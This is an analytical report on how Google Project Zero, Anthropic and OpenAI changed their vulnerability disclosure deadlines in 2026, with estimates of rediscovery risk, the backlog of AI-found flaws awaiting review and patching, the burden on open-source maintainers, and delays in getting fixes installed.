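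In July 2025 Project Zero also began announcing its reports within a week of sending them. According to Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), each announcement would name the vendor or project, the product, and the dates of the report and the deadline. The security expert Bruce Schneier had mixed feelings about the change. Attackers can learn from these announcements which products are worth searching, though not what the flaws are, and AI has made searching easier. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can build exploits from public clues of this general kind, and that embargoes protect less as a result.

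Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced the current policy, "Full X", on 13 November. The team publishes the details of a flaw X days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. X is 90 at present and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. The announcement does not specify which deadline will apply to reports already in progress on those dates.

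Silvanovich gives three reasons. First, AI helps attackers find flaws faster and makes it more likely that several people will find the same one. Second, attackers can work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately, so she thinks the 30 days for installation only gave users "a false sense of secrecy". Third, the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it no longer has time to negotiate over each one. Under the old rule, its staff often wrote to a vendor several times to agree on whether a flaw counted as fixed. They will still track fixes, but the publication date no longer depends on them.

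The policy has few exceptions. A separate Google policy covers flaws that attackers are already using. Project Zero may publish early if someone else has made the details public, and will publish early if the vendor asks. It may allow more time for hardware flaws, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that vendors could not easily fix.

### Anthropic's deadlines

Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's 90-day deadline to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 days for the rest. The change applies to reports that Anthropic sends from 1 January 2027, a year before Project Zero moves to 30 days. Reports already open on 1 January keep their original deadline.

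Anthropic's policy is more flexible than Project Zero's. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows these adjustments:

- A vendor that is making progress as the deadline approaches may get 14 more days on request.
- For a flaw that attackers are already using, the target is seven days, with a possible seven more.
- If a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator, and it publishes when the normal deadline expires.
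- Anthropic can move a deadline when a fix is exceptionally complex or when events are beyond its control.

Once a fix is out, Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before it publishes full technical details, down from 45 under the old policy. It may shorten the wait if the details are already public and lengthen it if users will need unusually long to install the fix. It agrees a timetable with the vendor for flaws in critical infrastructure and flaws that require changing a technical standard. The deadlines do not cover findings that no human has reviewed, such as those from the company's free scanner for open-source projects. Anthropic has not announced which deadline those findings follow, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*.

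Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect its disclosure deadline, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* notes. Anthropic gives vendors less time for more serious flaws. Silvanovich argues that severity should not affect the deadline because it affects how much damage a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. Her argument is incomplete because the danger to users depends on both, so waiting is more dangerous when a flaw is severe. But publishing a severe flaw before it is fixed is also more dangerous, so a shorter deadline for severe flaws makes sense mainly as a way of telling vendors what to fix first. Anthropic usually accepts the maintainer's severity rating, so a maintainer who rates a flaw as medium gains 15 days.

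### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed deadline. The company usually publishes only with the vendor's consent, but it may publish without consent if, for example, attackers are using the flaw, the vendor doesn't respond or the vendor "has not acted with appropriate diligence". This avoids exposing a flaw just because a patch is a week late, but a slow vendor doesn't know when OpenAI will publish without its consent.

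In October 2026 OpenAI proposed a process for flaws that affect many products at once. The proposal came out of its work on PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* says that Calif, a security firm, found a critical PHP flaw using GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the security company Wiz independently discovered both of the flaws that PHP's maintainers eventually fixed. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* dates Calif's discovery to 11 August but credits Wiz with only one additional flaw.

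Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes the plan's five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix. They also use frontier models to look for ways round the fix and for similar flaws.
2. Affected organisations get a head start. A distributor might adapt the fix to an older version, and a security company might write filters that block attacks.
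3. The people handling the flaw tell governments. For PHP, these included the White House and CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency.
4. Once the fix and the disclosure plan are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the fix is released, the group publishes guidance and helps people install it.

Maintainers decide which organisations learn of a flaw before the public does. OpenAI suggests that they consider how many others an organisation protects, how long it needs to act and whether it can keep the flaw secret. Each participant receives only the information its job requires, such as a description of what an attack looks like in a network log or, for a few, a working exploit. The group reconsiders the timetable if the flaw leaks, attackers start using it, a public patch reveals it or work on the fix stalls.

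Telling more organisations lets more of them prepare, but it also makes a leak more likely. If each organisation had a 1% chance of leaking during an embargo, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with ten organisations, 40% with 50 and 87% with 200. The 1% is invented to show how quickly a small risk grows with the length of the list. The PHP embargo held for about ten weeks, but some details came out on 20 October, so the maintainers brought the release forward from 22 to 21 October. "They almost pulled it off," wrote Krazit (2026) in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*. Many sites had gone offline as a precaution.

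Other embargoes in 2026 went worse. According to Red Hat's *Beyond automation*, the researchers who found Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel, told the kernel's developers but not the companies that build operating systems on it. With another flaw, Dirty Frag, somebody leaked details early, and the researcher Hyunwoo Kim had to disclose it publicly before anyone could develop patches. Red Hat depends on early warnings, so it has an interest in more companies being told in advance. But its *The hidden costs of embargoes* (2015) also criticised secrecy, because embargoes leave most of an open-source community out of the work. Emily Fox, also of Red Hat, argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (2026) that AI's speed doesn't remove the need for a process run by people and based on trust.

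A standing organisation might handle this better than a new coalition for each flaw. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation launched Akrites with about 20 founding members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Red Hat. *Policy Pulse* reports that it will give critical open-source projects a shared response team and one standard disclosure process. OpenAI is still asking how long disclosure windows should be and how to fix old versions that no longer get updates. It has also asked whether governments or operators should be allowed to use a flaw to patch their own machines after losing administrative access to them.

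### A flaw fixed on day 47

The table compares these rules using an example from Project Zero's old policy, a flaw that the vendor fixes 47 days after the report. It shows when the public would get the details under each rule, assuming that no attacker is using the flaw and nobody leaks it.

| Rule | Details public | Compared with the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | Day 0 | 47 days before |
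| Project Zero in 2019 | About day 47 | About the same time |
| Project Zero's 90+30 rule (2021 to November 2026) | Day 77 | 30 days after |
| Project Zero's Full 90 (now, and the 2020 trial) | Day 90 | 43 days after |
| Project Zero's Full 60 (from 2 February 2027) | Day 60 | 13 days after |
| Project Zero's Full 30 (from 3 January 2028) | Day 30 | 17 days before |
| Anthropic, reports before 1 January 2027 | Day 92 for full details | 45 days after |
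| Anthropic from 1 January 2027, high or critical | Day 30 | 17 days before |
| The same, with a 14-day extension | Day 44 | 3 days before |
| Anthropic from 1 January 2027, other flaws | Day 45 | 2 days before |
| The same, with a 14-day extension | Day 77 for full details | 30 days after |
| OpenAI | No fixed day | Usually when the vendor agrees |

For this flaw, Full 90 is more lenient than the rule it replaced, since the details come out 13 days later. It is stricter for any flaw that takes more than 60 days to fix. If a fix takes 83 days, the details come out on day 90 instead of day 113 under 90+30, so users have seven days to update instead of 30. This brings back the incentive Willis wanted in 2020, because each day sooner that a vendor releases a fix gives users another day to install it.

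Under Full 30, the details of the flaw fixed on day 47 appear more than two weeks before the fix. A vendor can avoid leaving users exposed only by fixing the flaw faster or by protecting them in some other way, such as temporarily switching off the affected feature. If it released the fix on day 20, users would have ten days to install it before publication.

Anthropic's discretion matters a great deal near a deadline. If the flaw is of medium severity and the vendor gets no extension, Anthropic can publish on day 45, two days before the fix is ready. With an extension, the fix arrives in time and the full details stay private until day 77. For a high-severity flaw, the standard extension ends three days before the fix is ready, so the vendor would need Anthropic to use its broader power to adjust deadlines. That power would also matter if attackers were already using the flaw, because the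 target would then be seven days, or 14 with an extension.

### The chance that somebody else finds it

Keeping a flaw secret is worth less if other people are likely to find it. Let r be the chance that somebody else finds a particular flaw within a year. If that chance is spread evenly over the year, the flaw stays undiscovered for T days with probability (1 − r)^(T/365). The chance that somebody finds it within T days is therefore

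P(T) = 1 − (1 − r)^(T/365)

The table shows the formula's results for four values of r and the four deadlines now in use or planned. These results are illustrative and do not measure what happened to real reports.

| Yearly chance r | 30 days | 45 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| 50% | 6% | 8% | 11% | 16% |
| 90% | 17% | 25% | 32% | 43% |

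The lower two values come from 2017 studies. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the underlying flaws in a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws, mostly in browsers and phones, and estimated that others rediscovered 15% to 20% of them within a year. The estimates differ partly because people who keep exploits for years choose flaws that others are unlikely to notice, while thousands of researchers search browsers for rewards. Neither study could count rediscoveries by attackers who told nobody.

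At those rates a 90-day embargo was fairly safe. Even with r at 20%, someone else would find only about one flaw in 20 before the deadline. Cutting the deadline to 30 days would have lowered that share by less than four percentage points.

However, the formula probably gets the timing wrong. Herr, Schneier and Morris found that 13.9% of Android flaws were rediscovered within 60 days and 20% within 90, but only slightly more than 21% within 120. If the chance of rediscovery were the same every day, the 120-day figure would have been about 26%. Rediscoveries seem to cluster soon after the original find, perhaps because a new tool or technique sends many researchers to the same code at once. A new AI model could have the same effect, since many people will run it on the same popular software in the weeks after its release. The table may therefore understate the risk early in an embargo and overstate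 how many rediscoveries a 30-day deadline would prevent.

Nobody appears to have published a measured value of r for 2026. Anthropic reports "a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery" as models improve, and Silvanovich also says the risk has grown, but neither gives a figure. The available evidence consists of individual cases. Wiz found at least one of the PHP flaws during the embargo. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, a review by the vulnerability intelligence company VulnCheck, Garrity noted several flaws that maintainers seemed to have patched before Anthropic reported them. AISLE had found an OpenSSL flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it.

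These cases show that rediscovery happens, but we can't calculate a yearly rate from them without knowing how many flaws nobody else found. They also involve defenders, who report what they find. Attackers have reasons to keep quiet, though Willis wrote in 2020 that his team regularly found flaws that attackers had already exploited. Anthropic could probably estimate r better than anyone else. It had reported more than 5,000 flaws to open-source projects by 2 November, according to Anthropic (2026), and maintainers usually know when two people have reported the same flaw.

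The disclosure deadline also starts only when the finder reports the flaw, so it doesn't cover any wait before then. Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to report all the candidate flaws it then had, at the pace of its first two months. Even if r, the yearly chance of rediscovery, is 20%, someone else would have about a two in five chance of finding a flaw that waited that long.

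### Publishing flaws that nobody has fixed

Vendors' main objection to short deadlines is that publishing an unfixed flaw reveals it to every attacker. Project Zero consulted the vendors it reports to most often, and they warned that an immediate change to its deadline policy would expose unfixed flaws while they were still improving their processes. The team accepted the point and spread the change over almost 14 months. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* lists the vendors' other concerns, including that some might see the deadline as impossible and stop trying to meet it. Anthropic gave about six weeks' notice before moving straight to a 30-day deadline, but it offers more ways to extend a deadline than Project Zero does.

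The rediscovery formula gives a rough estimate of how many missed deadlines would make a shorter deadline worse than a longer one. Suppose that vendors would fix a group of flaws on day 90 under a 90-day deadline. Under a 30-day deadline, they would fix most of the flaws by day 30 and the rest on day 90, but the finder would publish the rest before they were fixed. If r is 90%, somebody else would learn of 43% of the flaws before the fix under the 90-day deadline. The 30-day deadline would reduce that share only if vendors missed it for fewer than 32% of the flaws. If r is 20%, the limit is under 4%. In general, the limit equals the chance of rediscovery in the 60 days that the shorter deadline saves.

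This calculation favours short deadlines because it assumes that a flaw known to one other person, who may be a defender, is as bad as a flaw known to everyone. The true limit is therefore probably lower, unless publication gives users a way to protect themselves before the fix arrives. If vendors don't speed up, a shorter deadline mostly gives flaws to attackers sooner.

The PHP case shows the harm a rigid deadline could do. The maintainers needed 71 days from Calif's discovery to release a fix, because they had to make major changes to the language's engine. A 60-day deadline counted from the discovery would have made the flaws public 11 days before the fix, and a 30-day deadline 41 days before, on software that runs most of the web. Anthropic's exception for complex fixes would probably have covered the case. Under Full 30, the maintainers would have needed one of Project Zero's rare exceptions.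 But Wiz's discovery shows that keeping the flaws secret for ten weeks was also risky.

Deadlines can also distort a vendor's priorities. Vendors told Project Zero that they might fix the flaws it reports ahead of more dangerous ones from reporters who set no deadline. Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys called this kind of objection "a fair response, but the alternative was letting attackers set the deadline", as Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* reports. That doesn't answer the objection, because attackers could also be about to find the more dangerous flaw. Silvanovich has a better reply, which is that she hopes the gradual schedule will push vendors to improve their whole process until they can fix every reported flaw quickly. Until then, a vendor with a fixed number of engineers may well fix a less dangerous flaw first.

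### The burden on maintainers

Volunteers often can't hire more engineers to meet a deadline, as large companies can. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry attack in 2017, fears that maintainers "are just going to burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Silvanovich replied that volunteer projects had taken under 30 days to fix every flaw her team reported in 2026, except for one that took 31.

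Silvanovich's figures are good evidence that volunteers can fix a well-documented flaw within a month. They are weaker evidence about burnout, because a maintainer can meet every deadline for a year and then quit. Project Zero also reports only serious flaws and checks them carefully, while many maintainers spend their time on reports of much lower quality. Silvanovich says that her policy assumes good reports and that vendors may reasonably treat poor ones differently. But if other finders copy the 30-day deadline and not the checking, maintainers will face the same pressure without reports good enough to help them.

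If volunteers are already this fast, a shorter deadline will mainly affect companies that are slower. That seems to be what Project Zero intends.

Anthropic also tries to reduce the burden on maintainers by promising to include guidance and, where possible, a candidate fix with each report, and to agree on a manageable pace before it sends a project a large number of findings. The pace may matter more than the deadline, because a maintainer who can give two flaws a month proper attention can't fix 40 in 30 days, however good the reports are. The drawback of a slow pace is that the unsent findings stay private with no deadline.

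### VulnCheck's criticism of Anthropic

A deadline works only if vendors believe the finder will keep to it. In about June 2026, Garrity compared Anthropic's public dashboard with the 90-day deadline in its policy. Ten findings had passed the deadline without being published, and another 168 would reach it within 30 days. The dashboard had shown the same 27 patched flaws since its launch almost three weeks earlier, although Anthropic's announcement had mentioned 88 published advisories.

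He also thought the policy contradicted itself. It said Anthropic aimed to share details "after 90 days, or after a patch is released, whichever comes first", but also that it would generally wait 45 days after a patch before publishing "full technical details". The two statements are compatible if Anthropic publishes a short description first and the full details later, but the policy never explained the difference. Together with the extension and the power to adjust deadlines, this ambiguity made it hard for a vendor to work out the actual date. The November version has new numbers but keeps both statements, and it still doesn't define what Anthropic publishes at each step.

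Garrity also criticised the dashboard's usefulness to defenders. It listed CVE numbers for only 14 of its flaws, although all of them had one, so a security team could not easily match an entry to its own records. It also gave severity ratings without the measurements behind them, even though Anthropic had acknowledged that Claude tended to overestimate severity. This matters more under the new policy, which gives maintainers 30 or 45 days depending on the flaw's rating.

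VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it benefits when companies publish more of it. But Anthropic's November announcement largely confirmed the complaint about overdue reports. The company acknowledged that it still had unpublished high- and critical-severity reports that were more than 90 days old. It gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days and said it would then publish the reports on its dashboard. Help Net Security observed that these flaws had already outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one.

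Holding the reports back may have been better for users if the flaws were still unfixed. But it also showed maintainers that the deadline was negotiable, which weakens the main reason for having one. The extra 30 days end in mid-December, about two weeks before the shorter deadlines begin. How Anthropic handles the overdue reports will show maintainers how seriously to take the new deadlines.

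## The capacity to check and fix what models find

People who set a deadline for publishing a flaw assume that somebody can check the report and write a fix in time. Models now find flaws much faster than people can check or fix them. In May 2026, six weeks into Project Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that progress on software security used to depend on how quickly people could find vulnerabilities, and now depends on how quickly they can verify, disclose and patch them. Its public dashboard covers one large part of this work, scanning open-source projects with Claude models. By 2 November the models had found 37,966 possible vulnerabilities, and Anthropic knew of fixes for 629.

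### From candidate to patch

The dashboard starts with candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before any triage. Anthropic sends some candidates to one of six outside security firms, which tries to reproduce the flaw, judges its severity and writes a report for the maintainers. A finding counts as confirmed if the firm decides the flaw is real. Anthropic sends other candidates straight to the maintainers with no independent check, sometimes because the maintainers asked for them.

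A finding counts as reported once Anthropic has sent it and as acknowledged once a maintainer has replied. It counts as patched once the maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied. The table compares the November figures with the 22 May figures from The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* (2026).

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
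|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 (8.3% of candidates) | 6,376 (16.8%) |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8% of reviewed) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported after review | 467 (27.1% of confirmed) | 1,862 (31.0%) |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged | 1,451 (90.9% of reports) | 3,635 (71.5%) |
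| Known to be patched | 97 (6.1% of reports) | 629 (12.4%) |

The firms have checked only one in six candidates and confirmed nearly all of those. Anthropic has passed less than a third of the confirmed flaws on to maintainers, which it blames on a shortage of people. Maintainers have fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

The reviewed and patched shares have both doubled since May, while the acknowledged share has dropped by about 19 points. Maintainers had replied to 63% of the reports added between the two dates. Some of those reports were new, but Anthropic also links the figure to the growing number of security reports maintainers receive from all sources.

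Maintainers seem to patch the worst flaws first. In May, Anthropic estimated that 530 of its reports concerned high- or critical-severity flaws. Maintainers had patched 75 of these, or 14%. That leaves 22 patches for the other 1,066 reports, or 2%.

### How long the backlog would take to clear

In the 164 days between the two sets of figures, the models added about 91 candidates a day. The outside firms reviewed 27 a day, and Anthropic sent another 13 a day straight to maintainers. Maintainers released about three fixes a day. The table shows how long each queue would take to clear at those rates if nothing new joined it, assuming that no finding went through both routes.

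| Queue on 2 November 2026 | Size | Cleared per day | Time to clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates neither reviewed nor reported | 28,365 | 40 | 1.9 years |
| Confirmed by a firm but not reported | 4,147 | 8.5 | 1.3 years |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 4,458 | 3.2 | 3.8 years |

New findings keep arriving, so at these rates none of the queues would clear. The first queue grew by about 8,400 between May and November. Anthropic sent maintainers between six and seven reports for every fix they released. Garrity estimated in June that Anthropic would need 2.4 years to report everything it had found, but at the average pace since May, reporting the rest would take more than four years.

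The averages don't show that manual review has recently fallen further behind the discovery of new candidates. On 8 October, Anthropic said it had found more than 29,000 candidates and manually reviewed about 6,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Less than four weeks later, it had found nearly 9,000 more but reviewed only a few hundred more.

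Some candidates don't need a fix, either because they are wrong or because maintainers reasonably decide to leave a real bug alone, for example when the affected code is hard for an attacker to reach. But in May, Anthropic expected that nearly 3,900 of the candidates it already had would prove to be of high or critical severity. That is six times the number of fixes it knew of in November, for bugs of any severity.

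### How far to trust the counts

All of these figures come from Anthropic, which benefits from a large number of findings. Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that the company withheld the details and just said "trust us". The hashes that Anthropic posts can later prove that it knew of a flaw, but not that the flaw is real. They cover only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, about a fifth of the candidates.

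The count of fixes is probably too low. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, and in May Anthropic said it had to look for those fixes itself, using Claude. VulnCheck keeps its own count by searching CVE records, advisories and Linux kernel changes. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity credits Anthropic with 442 CVEs, whereas the dashboard lists 230. Some of the extra CVEs may come from work the dashboard doesn't cover.

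The same article counts far fewer fixes, 217, and only 15 between early September and early November. These figures come from the ledger, Anthropic's list of individual findings, which probably records many fixes late because it gives a project's name and the type of flaw only after the disclosure period ends. Garrity (2026) had noted in September, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, that the dashboard showed 421 fixes when the ledger showed 202. By November the dashboard showed 629, so maintainers had released about 208 fixes in two months, a little over three a day. Fixes therefore continued at roughly the summer's rate, although Garrity claims they stalled.

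He also treats the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as proof that other people find flaws while Anthropic holds them back. The glossary defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own, so the count is not evidence of rediscovery by outsiders. By 8 October, Anthropic had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 reports without outside review. The November total for these reports is 3,225, because the company stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. Roughly a third of the unreviewed reports therefore seem to have been repeats or mistakes, and maintainers had to read them. Because of these corrections, the table also understates how many reports Anthropic sent between May and November.

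The patched share looks worse than it is because many reports are recent. The September ledger contained about 2,300 reported findings, so more than half of November's 5,087 were less than about ten weeks old. But even if all 629 fixes were for the older reports, only about a quarter of those reports would have been fixed.

The 94.2% confirmation rate is less impressive than it looks because it includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers will never fix. Anthropic also sends the firms the findings that look most serious first, so the reviewed findings are not a random sample. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports this objection from Echo, a software security company, which adds that Anthropic has published no accuracy figure for the unreviewed findings.

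### Why the work is slow

Whoever checks a report must first reproduce the flaw. That can mean building the right version of the program and working out how the faulty code could run in practice. Anthropic or one of the firms also looks for an existing fix before writing to the maintainers.

Judging severity takes knowledge that is often missing from the source code. Mythos Preview rated a flaw in Temporal Server, a program that coordinates long-running tasks, as critical because an attacker could interfere with other users' work. The maintainers rated it low, at 2.3 out of 10, because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. Help Net Security reports that the model's rating differed from the later assessment for 14 of the first 27 flaws with CVE numbers, and was too high for 13 of them. According to Garrity, among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had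 rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers who worked through the reports in the model's order would often fix less serious flaws first.

Duplicates waste time because somebody has to read each report closely to recognise that the flaw is already known. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says that the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities, now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and that the average report is three times as long. Google attributes this to people using AI agents both to find flaws and to write them up. It doesn't give the total number of reports, so the share of duplicates is unknown. The rise fits the claim that several people are now more likely to find the same flaw, but duplicates would also increase if many more people were searching and flaws were no easier to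 find.

Then somebody has to design a fix that closes the flaw without breaking programs that rely on the old behaviour. For PHP this meant changing the language's engine, which took more than two months. Most fixes are much quicker. Anthropic said in May that high- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average. That average covers only bugs that maintainers had already patched, so it leaves out the slow ones, but it is consistent with Project Zero's finding that volunteers nearly always fixed its reports within 30 days. Once somebody starts on a well-documented flaw, the fix doesn't take long, and most of the delay seems to come before anyone starts.

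Many open-source maintainers do this work as volunteers in their spare time. At curl, the rate of security reports has doubled in the past year, according to the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, was complaining about "shitty reports" from AI at the start of 2026, according to heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they had no capacity left, and some asked it to slow down so that they had time to design patches. The number of published flaws falls when people go on holiday or get sick, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).

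The load is also uneven. The 680 projects that received reports have made 629 known fixes. Some projects fixed several flaws, so many others must have fixed none.

### Companies that fix their own code

A company that scans its own software doesn't need to find a volunteer, agree an embargo or convince an outside maintainer that the flaw is real. In the first three weeks of Anthropic's Claude Security, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, or about 100 a day. Anthropic also says this was faster than open-source patching because companies can change their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure.

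None of this work appears on the dashboard. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that only the open-source part of the programme can be measured from outside, and that flaws partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products don't show up. The dashboard therefore understates Glasswing as a whole.

Companies aren't keeping up with the models either. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, and Anthropic's open-source scanning added about 5,500 by October. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) adds that only 33 organisations supplied data and that there had been over 9,300 patches so far. That is about 7% of the vulnerabilities, compared with 12% for open-source reports. The comparison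 is rough, because one patch can fix several flaws, companies may deliberately leave minor ones for later, and the open-source share leaves out confirmed flaws that Anthropic hasn't reported. But it suggests that paid engineers fix many more flaws than volunteers do, though not a larger share of what the models find.

Companies outside the programme describe the same problem. Echo surveyed more than 80 senior US security leaders in July. Of these, 37% said their biggest barrier to securing their software supply chain was detecting more vulnerabilities than they could fix. Only 11% planned to spend their next investment on more detection. Echo sells products in this area, but the results match Anthropic's account.

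### The count for the whole industry

ITPro reports that VulnCheck counted 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 before the year was over, about double the total for 2025. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) had counted 49,972 CVEs for 2025. Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026) reports that FIRST's February forecast for 2026 had a median of about 59,000. In June, FIRST raised its forecast to about 66,000, which VulnCheck's count passed well before the end of the year.

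FIRST attributes the increase mostly to AI tools, but some of it comes from GitHub and VulnCheck adding records for older flaws. The flaws publicly credited to AI are also a small minority. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) could attribute only 1,061 to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of the year, and the 442 that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic by November are about 0.5% of the year's total. The true share found with AI is certainly higher, because finders don't have to say what tools they used, but nobody knows by how much.

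The number of flaws is a poor measure of the danger. Attackers had used 14 of those 1,061 flaws, or 1.3%, which is roughly the rate for all vulnerabilities. FIRST therefore expects the workload to stay steady for teams that patch live systems, because they can concentrate on the small group of flaws that attackers use or soon will. It tells teams that maintain code to prepare for about double the work, because they have to triage a report before they know whether it matters.

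### What the remedies have delivered

Anthropic's main concession to maintainers is to pace its reports, as it promises in its disclosure policy for all flaws except those being actively exploited. The average number of reports per project rose only from 5.7 in May to 7.5 in November, because Anthropic spread the reports over 680 projects instead of 281. That average is manageable, although some projects will have received far more.

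Pacing reports moves the queue from the maintainers to Anthropic without reducing the work. In November, Anthropic had about 4,100 confirmed findings that it hadn't reported, some of them probably duplicates. Maintainers can't fix flaws they don't know about, and the wait can also waste reviewers' effort. In September, the ledger contained 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them.

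Anthropic labels the candidate patches in its reports by origin and offers to help maintainers get them ready to ship. This should save time, but the dashboard doesn't record how many reports came with a patch or how many of those patches maintainers accepted. The patched share has doubled since May, but it would have risen anyway as the reports got older, so the increase doesn't show whether the candidate patches helped. Anthropic could show this by publishing how many of them maintainers merged unchanged, rewrote or rejected.

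The same gap makes it hard to judge AI-written fixes in general. A correct fix has to close the flaw, leave everything else working and add no new flaw. The 2,100 patches made with Claude Security and the 9,300 reported in October show that companies are willing to ship fixes that models helped to find or write, but neither figure includes how many later needed a second fix. The harmful change that Anthropic's scanner proposed to curl is a single case, so it can't give an error rate. It does mean that maintainers still have to understand each proposed fix, so a candidate patch reduces the work of writing a fix more than the work of understanding it.

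That change came from OSS Scanner, a free service that opened on 8 October. Anthropic modelled it on OSS-Fuzz, Google's free testing service for open-source software. Maintainers of critical projects apply, and Anthropic repeatedly scans their code with its strongest models and sends them the findings without human review. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the company as saying it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

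Stenberg writes that the curl maintainer Max Dymond applied at the end of October and that the project received its first message on 5 November. According to VulnCheck, curl had published 34 reports by 9 November, of which its maintainers had judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed nine. They had therefore rejected about three-quarters of the reports they had assessed. Some of those may still have been real bugs, which is all the outside firms check for when they confirm 94% of findings. Curl is also unusually well audited, so a scanner has less to find. A neglected project would probably get more genuine findings for the same effort, but it would have fewer people to sort them.

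Garrity objects that the service shifts the work of validation onto maintainers. That is true, but maintainers choose to join, and a project that wants to see everything no longer has to wait for one of the six firms. The service suits projects with a security team better than it suits a lone volunteer. Help Net Security reports that eligible maintainers can also apply for six months of free access to Claude, which could help them sort the findings.

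Funding could pay for more people to check and fix what models find. In May, Anthropic announced a partnership with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers process and triage reports. Alpha-Omega used Mythos to scan two projects of the Apache Software Foundation, which supports hundreds of open-source projects. The foundation's security team found these early results "specific, well-reasoned, and detailed enough to provide value", according to its *Security scanning at Foundation scale*. With a donation from Anthropic, the foundation then began to scan more of its code. It was also responding to the growing number of AI-written reports from strangers, since anyone can now run a model over a codebase and forward the output.

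Apache describes this as work in progress, and two scans are limited evidence. Apache has a central team that can read the results before they reach a volunteer, which most small projects lack. Funding more such teams would cost more than giving maintainers free access to models, but it would add people at the stages where the queues are longest.

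## Landing a fix upstream and getting it installed

Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix. But the fix protects only the people who install it, and for much software several other groups have to act before users can install it.

### From a finished fix to a protected user

After the maintainers land a fix and release it, other people still have to package, test and install it. Administrators rarely install PHP straight from the project, as Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) points out. They usually get it from a Linux distribution or a community repository, so each distributor has to build its own package. If the distribution still supports an older version, somebody also has to adapt the fix to that version (backporting). A careful administrator then tries the package on a spare machine, because an update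 that breaks a shop's website costs money at once, while the flaw may never cost anything.

The old code can keep running even after a fix is installed. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* (2026), a guide to the October flaws, advises administrators to restart every PHP process after updating and to rebuild any software images that include PHP. They should also check which version answers requests, because a server can hold more than one copy of PHP.

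An upstream fix goes through two delays before users install it. The upstream patch gap is the time between the upstream fix and when downstream products include it. The patch gap is the time between when a fix is released to users and when they install it. Willis drew the distinction in July 2025 because more of the flaws Project Zero found were in chips and their drivers, which reach users only inside another company's product.

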